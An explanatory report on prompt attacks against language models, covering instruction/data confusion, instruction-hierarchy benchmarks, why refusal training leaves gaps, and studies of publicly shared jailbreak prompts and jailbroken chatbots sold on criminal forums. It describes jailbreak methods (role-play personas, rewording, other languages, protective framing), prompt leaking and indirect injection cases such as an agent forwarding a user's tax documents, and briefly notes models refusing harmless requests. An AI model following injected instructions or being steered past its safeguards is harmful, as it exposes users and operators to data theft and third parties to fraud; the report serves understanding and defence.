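# Undocumented prompt attacks on language models: guardrail bypass, data leakage and the market for attacks

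## What prompt attacks are and what makes one undocumented

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, as do assistants that read a company's email or search its files. Developers want these products to refuse some requests and keep some information private. A prompt attack is input text written to make a model, or a product that uses one, act against the intentions of its developer or operator. Guardrails are measures meant to stop harmful output: training the model to refuse requests, filters, limits on access, and monitoring.

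Such attacks have circulated on social media since ChatGPT first came out. Many work before the developer hears of them, and some change hands for money. An attack counts here as undocumented if it works and there is no record of it that the affected developer or other defenders can consult. (The word is a description, not an industry standard.)

### One stream of text

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on another company's model. The shop, as operator, writes a system prompt with standing instructions on tone, topics and limits, which customers usually do not see. When a customer types a question, the shop's software fetches the returns policy, perhaps also the customer's last email, and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. It joins all of this into one long text, with short markers showing where each part came from, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models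 process. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a single prompt containing an operator's rules, a user's instruction, two worked examples and the retrieved documents.

Older software can keep instructions separate from data. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms and got the database to run them, which is called SQL injection. Programmers learned to stop it with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no such separation. His example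 is a recruiting system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may treat it as an instruction, because the model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions.

A model can follow instructions in the text it is processing even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client in which the model was told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a colleague planning a team event emailed to ask for a quick confirmation, the model replied with one.

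To measure the weakness, the researchers built 9,160 test items. Each combines a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, with an unrelated question that has a one-word answer, for example what a group of crows is called (a murder). They tested each item twice, once with the question in the instructions and once with it in the data. The separation score covers only the items where the model's output contained the answer when the question was in the instructions. It is the share of these where the output did not contain the answer when the question was in the data. Perfect separation would give a score of 100%. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, with GPT-4 at 20.8%.

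These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the basic test was a little hard on them because it put the data in the user's slot, where models are trained to follow instructions. Clearer wording in the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though it still failed on hundreds of items, and GPT-4 had also been used to help write the test. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raised the average score of the seven models that the researchers could retrain to 95.5%. It also made them less useful, as they answered only 50.0% of the stray questions placed in the instructions, down from 67.8%.

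Developers have since put much work into an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which covers system, developer, user and tool instructions. (A tool is anything the model can call on, such as a search engine or a mailbox.) Training GPT-5-Mini on staged conflicts raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. This suggests that following the ranking is a learned behavior, which more training can strengthen but no separate mechanism enforces.

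Models vary widely in how reliably they follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each, and the share of cases in which they followed the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when the conflicting text came from the user and 69.6% when it was in a tool's output. The lower figure is more worrying because tool output is where a stranger's web page or email enters the model's input.

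A likely reason is that models judge where a passage comes from by its style more than by its marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a passage, such as user, tool or its own reasoning. They trained the probes on identical text under different markers, then tested them on passages whose style clashed with the marker. The model assigned text that sounded like a trusted source to that source, whatever its marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) hand over data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

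One remedy, proposed in *ASIDE* (2025), is to change the model itself so that it marks every token as instruction or data from the first layer onward. The model does this by rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token.

### Why training to refuse leaves gaps

Developers cannot list every request a model should refuse, so they train it on examples. The model first learns from a huge collection of general text, then practices following instructions and refusing requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for the failures of refusal training. A hypothetical book-club assistant, trained never to give away how a novel ends, provides a harmless example of both.

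The makers also trained the model to answer questions fully. When a reader asks for a complete account of the plot, a full answer would include the ending, which conflicts with the aim of withholding it. The reply depends on which aim has more influence on the model for that wording. Wei and colleagues call this conflict competing objectives. An attacker searches for wordings that make the model more likely to answer than refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger does not remove the conflict, because the training rewards both aims.

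Now suppose the assistant was trained to withhold endings only in English. It also reads Icelandic well, because its general training text included plenty of it, so a question in Icelandic may get the ending straight away. The cause is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can answer kinds of requests that its refusal training didn't cover. A larger model can be more vulnerable to this. For example, GPT-4 could follow requests in an unusual format that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand, including some that GPT-4 should have refused.

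The evidence for the two causes is decent but indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the companies' own safety tests. Each simple method worked on only a fraction of the requests, but for every request, at least one method worked on each model. When the researchers changed or inverted the wording meant to create the conflict between objectives, most or all of the effect disappeared, as their account predicts.

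The success rates are now out of date. Eva Wolfangel, a technology journalist quoted by the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, says that some once-reliable tricks hardly work any more, but that no chatbot has yet withstood every attempt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on the explanation, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it only a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure are still poorly understood. Many developers supplement refusal training with classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers.

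### Who attacks, who is harmed and what is lost

Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that people often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The terms differ in who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who bypasses the guardrails to get output that the model should refuse. The harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud. Most jailbreaks work for a limited set of requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them.

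In a prompt injection, an attacker's instructions override those of the application. The injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they are in content that the model reads, as in the CV example. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, which would exclude direct injection. Indirect injection deserves separate attention because the user is the victim and may notice nothing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks a browser agent to summarise unread email, one message contains hostile instructions, and the agent forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger.

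In prompt leaking, someone, normally a user, extracts the system prompt and so harms the operator. Rababah and colleagues imagine a nutrition company that has invested in a prompt for explaining dietary concepts to the public. A competitor with a copy could offer the same service without the development cost. Xia and colleagues write that a leaked prompt also helps attackers plan more targeted attacks.

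Training-data extraction also starts with a user, who gets the model to reproduce passages it memorised in training. This harms the people whose personal details appear in those passages, and they may never have used a chatbot.

These attacks can overlap, as when an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal its system prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but systematic data on its extent and severity is scarce. This finding covers AI misuse in general, and a scam email does not show whether its writer had to get past a guardrail.

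| Harm | Usual attack | Who bears it | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous assistance | Jailbreak | The public | Help towards a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, Bengio and colleagues report |
| Fraud and malware | Jailbreak | People and firms that criminals target | Scam messages, material for blackmail, malicious code |
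| Exposed business instructions | Prompt leaking | The operator | A competitor copies the prompt behind a paid service |
| Memorised personal data | Training-data extraction | People who appear in the training text | The model repeats a private person's contact details |
| Customer records | Indirect prompt injection | A company and its customers | An assistant with access to the records passes them to an outsider |
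| Unauthorised actions | Indirect prompt injection | The user, or the user's employer | In a demonstration by OpenAI, an agent that should have written an out-of-office reply sent the user's resignation to the chief executive |

### Who knows, and who can defend

At first only the finder knows of an attack. If the finder is an outsider, the developer cannot train against it or write a filter for it. If the finder is the developer, secrecy helps the defence. OpenAI trained a model to hunt for injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and OpenAI says the hunt produced strategies that had appeared neither in its human testing nor in outside reports. The company could retrain the agent before it saw the attacks in use. (Whether anybody else had privately found the same strategies, OpenAI could not know.)

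Once the finder shares or sells the attack privately, a group of people can use it while the developer still has no report. The developer then has to discover it by getting into the private channel, buying a copy or spotting strange traffic in its logs. A business that builds on the model is less likely to discover the attack because it sees only its own product's traffic.

A confidential report lets the developer retrain the model and adjust its filters. Unless someone passes the report on, the attack remains undocumented for everyone else, including businesses that depend on the model and other developers, even those whose models share the weakness.

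When an attack is public, any defender can prepare for it and any attacker can copy it. An attack can also be only partly public. Wei and colleagues informed OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing in 2023, and they explained the principles behind their attacks but withheld the exact prompts for the strongest ones. Meanwhile, other people were posting complete jailbreaks on a website where visitors voted for the best.

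Some defences work even against attacks the defenders have never seen. David C advises designers to assume that a model is easy to confuse and to limit what it can do when confused, so that a model reading a stranger's email has no more privileges than the stranger. He also recommends detailed logs. An attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and the failed ones leave traces.

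### How far the zero-day comparison holds

In software security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. An undocumented prompt attack is similar in that secrecy makes it valuable, and reporting or publishing it starts a race between those who repair and those who exploit. Unlike a zero-day, however, a prompt attack often does not depend on a particular flaw in a particular product.

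Rewording a known attack can make it work again. A good software patch removes the flaw, so it stops the exploit however it is phrased, but a model that has learned to refuse one text may still accept a paraphrase. David C warns against filters for known phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences mostly memorise familiar attacks. They cite tests in which human attackers who could adapt succeeded at rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks.

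Success is also a matter of probability, because models usually generate text with some randomness. The same attack can fail now and work a minute later. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an injection, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing. Some software exploits are unreliable too, but results for prompt attacks are normally given as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output as judged by the test's rules. Rating the severity of a jailbreak therefore requires considering how often it works.

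A zero-day normally affects one product, or several that share code, but one prompt attack may work on models from competing companies that share none. The strongest combination of methods that Wei and colleagues tried succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. Not every attack transfers this well. A popular role-play prompt in the same test succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Whole classes of attack overlap more widely. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Brave, itself a browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection. Disclosure rules that assume there is a single maker to notify are poorly suited to these cases.

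The fix is seldom a single patch. Claude v1.3 had apparently received special training against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the 2023 test. But it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, and other attack methods still worked. When OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against Atlas in 2025, it shipped a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. It conceded that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult, and compared the problem to web scams, which nobody expects a patch to fix.

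## Jailbreak prompts shared in public: the "Do Anything Now" study

Early users of ChatGPT posted many of their jailbreaks publicly, so researchers could copy and test them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out what they call the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts in circulation, *Do Anything Now*. The title comes from a famous prompt, usually shortened to DAN, which asks ChatGPT to play a character who can ignore OpenAI's rules.

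The final version of the paper covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. An earlier version covered 666, shared up to May 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets.

### How the researchers found the prompts

Shen and colleagues ranked Reddit forums by the number of posts mentioning ChatGPT, checked the top 20 and kept the three where jailbreaks were easy to identify, mostly by their tags. Discord servers are small communities that people join through an invite link. The researchers searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT, inspected the 20 with the most members and kept the six with channels for collecting prompts.

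The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it as one or if it came from a website devoted to jailbreaks. The two datasets had no such tags, so two of the researchers sorted those prompts by hand.

As a check, three people independently labelled 200 prompts from the jailbreak set and 200 from the ordinary set. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.925 out of 1 (Fleiss' kappa), which shows that people can recognise a jailbreak prompt. The labelling didn't test whether the prompts worked, which commenters under the posts often argued about.

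Jailbreak prompts may be harder to detect with software, because most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game. A filter that compares meanings would have difficulty separating the two.

### Who spread them

Many of the 1,405 prompts were variants of one another. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find 131 clusters. They call these clusters "communities", but the term refers to groups of similar prompts, not groups of people.

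About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families, on two sources over 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users keep spreading and adapting prompts that work. That is plausible, but a family with more postings will also tend to have a longer gap between its first and last posting.

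The original DAN family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord. The family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it.

A few people shared many of the prompts. The researchers identified 28 accounts that had curated jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most active, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from targeting GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

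Some Discord users asked each other in the comments not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One large family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and was close to undocumented during those months.

The earlier version of the paper concluded that jailbreak prompts were moving from public platforms to private ones. The final version, which adds seven months of data, instead describes a move towards websites that collect prompts. Users there had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service.

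### Putting forbidden questions to six models

To test whether the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy then restricted, such as fraud, malware and tailored legal advice. They picked five prompts from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They asked each model every question five times with each of the 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 trials per model (13 × 30 × 55 × 5). For comparison, they also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

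A trial was a success if the reply answered the question instead of refusing or evading it. ChatGLM, one of the six models tested, judged the replies. It agreed with human labels on 89.8% of 400 samples, so small differences between the results mean little.

| Model | Developer | Success with no jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
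| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | ZhipuAI | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | Databricks | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The averages are hard to interpret because the models answered many of the "forbidden" questions even without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions on political lobbying without one. With a jailbreak, the figure fell to 89.6%, partly because some prompts had the model play a character who refused tasks like writing campaign emails as too dull. The effect is much clearer on topics where the model normally refused. With a jailbreak, the share of questions GPT-3.5 answered rose from 0.7% to 63.2% on fraud and from 5.3% to 51.7% on illegal activity.

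Popularity was a poor guide to which prompts were dangerous. The researchers also tested 129 prompts chosen at random from the smaller families, and these succeeded 64.4% of the time on average. Sixteen had success rates above 95%, and eight of those came from Discord.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found much lower success rates. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts from similar places and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, drawing on 161 malicious questions. Human annotators scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. The researchers counted any score above 0 as a success, which is a lenient standard, yet the average success rate for each of their five prompt categories was only between 20% and 29%.

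Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, since Yu and colleagues had no category for legal or financial advice. This can't explain the whole gap, because Shen and colleagues found high rates on fraud too. Differences in the model versions or the judging may account for the rest. Comparisons within one study, such as the same model with and without a jailbreak, are more reliable than comparisons between the two studies.

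Both teams also asked whether longer prompts work better. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over 2023. Among their 55 test prompts, length and success had a rank correlation of 0.156, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.264 that was very unlikely to be chance. Longer prompts seem to work slightly better, but the effect is hard to detect without a large sample.

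Yu and colleagues also found four universal jailbreaks that people had posted publicly online. On average, these prompts worked more than half the time across all the malicious questions and all three models.

### How long the prompts kept working

Five of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time.

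A better way to test how long a prompt keeps working is to try it on successive versions of one model. The researchers ran their prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered from 2023. The average success rate of the 55 prompts was 68.5% on the March snapshot and 67.1% on the June snapshot, then dropped to 10.3% on the November snapshot. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

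Without a jailbreak, all three snapshots answered about 41% of the questions, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter in general. But when the researchers put one of the failed prompts in front of a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the November snapshot still refused. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard, and the refusal suggests that it reacted to the jailbreak text rather than the question.

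Automatically rewording the prompts undid some of this. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, and the best prompt got back up to 85.7%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat the original. Three prompts from the smaller families still had success rates above 80% on the November snapshot without any rewording, and two of them came from Discord. Three prompts are too few to prove anything, but they fit the idea that little-known jailbreaks keep working longer than famous ones.

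The researchers added three separate filters, one at a time, to the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own moderation tool cut the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, and the other two cut it by 3 points or less.

These figures are out of date, as all the models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier. More recent tests measure how much work a jailbreak takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

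Davies did not re-run the famous prompts of 2023, so his results don't give their current success rate. But those prompts have probably stopped working, at least in their original wording, on the best-defended models, which took 7 hours to jailbreak. Copying a prompt from a website takes seconds, so nobody would have needed 7 hours if the old ones still worked. They may still work on the models that took 10 minutes to jailbreak.

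In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes the early copied prompts as largely unverified and often useless. The security company Bitsight studied jailbreak activity from July 2025 to July 2026 and saw users moving beyond fixed prompts to other methods, such as disguising their requests.

### Who can write a jailbreak, and why people do it

Copying a prompt takes no skill. To see whether ordinary people can also invent one, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had all used ChatGPT before. They classed the half who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the other half as experts. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, and participants could try as often as they liked.

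Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly, as did 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused all of these requests. Some novices never got any further. The experts were more likely to get a detailed answer, usually by imitating prompts they already knew. But other novices also succeeded, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. Several novices presented the request as a way to protect someone, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

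Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues also built an automated system in which a model repeatedly rewrote 766 of the participants' failed prompts, and 729 of them then worked.

So beginners could jailbreak GPT-3.5, at least for this task. The task was easy, though: in the test of the 448 collected prompts, misinformation had the highest success rate of the six kinds of harmful request, and GPT-4 resisted better than GPT-3.5. The experiment is weak evidence about whether a beginner could get a current model to help with a weapon.

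People's reasons for trying to jailbreak models are harder to measure. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. Some interviewees worked at Microsoft or Google, and the group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

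The interviewees' main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm language models might do. They borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. Few thought of their work as engineering. One compared it to hacking at something with a machete, and others preferred to talk of spells and alchemy.

Inie and colleagues call the activity red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses. They describe it as non-malicious, partly because they looked for people who shared jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews also took place before much of a market for attacks had developed. They explain why a hobbyist in 2022 would spend an evening on a jailbreak and post it for free, but they don't establish what share of attackers are hobbyists.

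### Where jailbreaks circulate in 2026

By 2026, some people were selling jailbreaks, not just sharing them as a hobby. Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms, published research on where jailbreakers gather. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, they discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, promote them on X (formerly Twitter) and sell them on the messaging app Telegram.

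Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, told IT Brew that jailbreaking was once a niche interest and now has a "division of labor" between platforms. He sees X as a gateway because posts there often link to Discord, but he called this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. IT Brew gives no counts for any platform, so the roles he describes are best read as an experienced observer's impressions.

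ZeroFox's *Flash Report* from June 2026 supports the part about Telegram. It describes sellers there offering jailbreaks for recent Claude models, though their claims don't prove that the jailbreaks work.

The 2023 study by Shen and colleagues did not collect data from 4chan or Telegram, so some of the trade may have been there all along. Comparing these findings with that study therefore doesn't establish that jailbreakers left Reddit for those platforms.

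### What public collections cannot count

All of these studies can only include prompts that somebody posted where a researcher could find them. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Discord, which they describe as a private platform, but only from large servers that advertised in a public directory and had a channel for sharing prompts. Their data would not include jailbreaks shared within a small group that never listed its server, or found by a person who told no one.

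The 1,405 prompts are therefore a minimum for what was in circulation, and they can't be used to estimate how many others existed. The missing prompts are also unlikely to resemble the ones collected. Someone who wants a jailbreak to last, or hopes to sell it, has a good reason to keep it secret, so public collections probably overrepresent hobbyists relative to criminals.

There are signs of this private exchange. Stevens reports that Bitsight found jailbreak activity in direct messages as well as on forums. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions Cambridge research on the armed group Boko Haram. The researchers found that the group had used language models to develop explosives and that its cells trained each other in jailbreaking.

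The gap also makes the lifetimes harder to interpret. When a family of prompts disappears from Reddit, an outside observer can't tell whether the developer blocked it or its users took an improved version somewhere private.

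## Jailbroken chatbots for sale: the Malla study and the market of 2026

Someone with a working jailbreak can build it into a chatbot and charge for access instead of posting it for free. The customer types ordinary requests and never sees the jailbreak. Sellers began advertising such chatbots on criminal forums in 2023, under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe *Malla* as the first systematic study of these chatbots. "Malla" is their abbreviation for malicious applications of large language models.

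The Malla study covered 212 of these applications; 14 were commercial services and the rest were free. All date from 2023, and the market has changed since. The study is still useful because the researchers bought products and tested them at length, while many later accounts rely on sellers' claims.

### Finding the sellers and buying from them

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the remainder by hand. Only 25 listings offered a malicious chatbot. These came from 11 sellers, and one seller had posted 11 of the 25.

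The first of these listings appeared on 12 April 2023. Most of the growth came in July and August, when the number rose from two to 12.

The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and offered to pay if they didn't get one. They obtained nine of the 14 services this way, two for free and seven by paying. The seller of a service named DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do, and turned them away. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised on their websites to email access once a payment went through, but the researchers paid and received nothing. Other forum users reported the same problem. The tests therefore don't include WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two best-known products of 2023.

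The free applications came from Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can combine an existing model with their own prompt and publish the result. The researchers searched both sites for suspicious applications and asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and scam websites. They sent every request three times and counted an application as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable. Under this rather generous rule, 198 applications counted as malicious.

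### What ran behind the chatbots

The sellers had mostly put a new name on somebody else's model. The researchers saw this in the source code of two services. For others, they watched the network traffic or looked at the page where the seller hosted the chatbot.

Lin and colleagues had only hints about which model three of the services used, so they trained a classifier to identify a model from its answers. They sent the same malicious requests to six candidate models and collected 15,114 answers, from which the classifier learned to tell the models apart. In testing, its precision and recall were both 0.87. It could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled a service that used another model. Its results for the three services agreed with the sellers' claims and with the clues in the traffic.

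The table shows what the researchers found behind the nine services, along with the price and two of the test results. The last two columns give the share of answers that passed every automatic check for that kind of output.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model | Jailbreak prompt | Malicious code | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | None identified | Yes | 22% | 0% |
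| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | None identified | Yes | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Probably | 67% | 25% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | None identified | 19% | 0% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | No | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | No | 52% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | No | 63% | 13% |
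| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | No | 21% | 13% |

A jailbreak prompt was therefore the core of three of the nine services, and probably of a fourth, EscapeGPT. Lin and colleagues list EscapeGPT in one place as using an uncensored model, one that answers harmful requests without filtering. But elsewhere they report that its traffic contained the name GPT-3.5 and a setting labelled "jailbreak", and that the part of its prompt they recovered resembled a public one.

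CodeGPT and MakerGPT had no identified model behind them, so they were probably prompts for the buyer to paste into an ordinary chatbot. Four other services needed no jailbreak. Three used Davinci models, older OpenAI products that would answer harmful requests, and the fourth used an unrestricted version of Meta's Llama 2.

Of the 198 free applications, 197 contained a jailbreak prompt, and 174 of them used GPT-3.5. The makers of 143 applications had left the prompt visible. The researchers extracted the prompts of 54 of the other 55 with a well-known prompt-leaking attack.

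This affects whether a jailbreak inside a product can stay undocumented. Any customer who knows how to leak a prompt can probably copy the jailbreak, and so can the developer of the model the seller uses. The developer also receives the full prompt with every request, but still has to notice the jailbreak among all its other traffic. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both hosting sites.

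### How good the products were

To test quality, the researchers sent each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. They took the requests from the sellers' own adverts, which should have favoured the services. Code had to compile and get past VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Emails had to be easy to read and get past a spam filter.

The services that relied on a jailbreak mostly did badly, apart from EscapeGPT. Only 14% of XXXGPT's answers to requests for code contained any code, presumably because GPT-3.5 was still refusing much of the time. The figure for Evil-GPT and DarkGPT was 100%. WolfGPT's emails did best against the spam filter partly because they were short, averaging 67 words against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words the filter looks for.

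A higher price did not mean a better service. BadGPT cost $120 a month and failed at nearly everything, while Evil-GPT cost $10. Lin and colleagues note that even the most expensive service, at $199 a month, cost about half as much as a $399 computer worm. But this is only one comparison, and the worm's buyer got a finished program.

Output that passed the automatic checks would not necessarily have worked in an attack. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the code samples that had passed and found that four did nothing malicious. The researchers also had the services write 50 programs to exploit two known flaws in the open-source software VICIdial. Of these, 22 compiled and none succeeded. The services also wrote 39 programs to attack a training website with deliberately weak security, and seven worked.

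The services' phishing emails were less convincing than those criminals wrote without AI. In a survey of 83 American adults, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, but only 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants were generally suspicious, and also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing.

A customer could also have produced much the same output for free. Lin and colleagues found 96 public jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5 and compared the resulting code with code generated by the services. On average the code had little in common, but the closest matches scored 0.84 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In one pair, the code differed only in its comments.

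### What WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues' best-known figure is their estimate that WormGPT took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or nearly $16,000 a month. They found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used for payments, one for Bitcoin and one for Ethereum. Payments to such addresses are public, so the researchers could add up the 27 bitcoin and 57 ether payments that arrived in that period. They report checking that the amounts fitted WormGPT's prices.

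The figure is probably rough. The paper values the 0.241 bitcoin in payments at $26,783, but bitcoin traded below $32,000 that summer, so they would have been worth less than $8,000. The 2.41 ether would have been worth more than the stated $1,542. Either the dollar total is much too high or the coin amounts contain errors. The average payments, about $990 in bitcoin and $27 in ether, are also odd for a service that cost €109 a month.

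Even a correct total would show only what people paid. The researchers paid and got no access, so some of the income probably came from customers who received nothing.

WormGPT's creator announced its closure, blaming media attention. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the name as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI that many imitators now use. Their products share no code with the original and often just pass requests to commercial models such as Grok. The Record quotes similar research from the security company Cato Networks, which found that newer versions of WormGPT adapt existing models.

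By March 2024, only four of the nine 2023 services that the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January, and two because their websites had disappeared. Yet 24 of the 25 original listings were still online, so counting adverts can greatly overstate how many products are available.

### What is for sale in 2026

According to Rapid7, the main goods of 2026 are prompt packs, wrappers, open-weight models, and stolen accounts and API keys. A wrapper passes customers' requests to someone else's model, often with a jailbreak added. An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can run or alter it. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid model at the key owner's expense.

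| Goods | Does it need a prompt attack? | What can stop it working |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pack | Yes, the attack is the product | The developer retrains the model or adds a filter |
| Wrapper | Usually, but the seller supplies it | The same, or the supplier closes the seller's account |
| Uncensored open-weight model | No | Little, once someone has a copy. A hosted version can go offline |
| Stolen account or key | Not for access, but the model's guardrails still apply | The owner or the provider cancels it |

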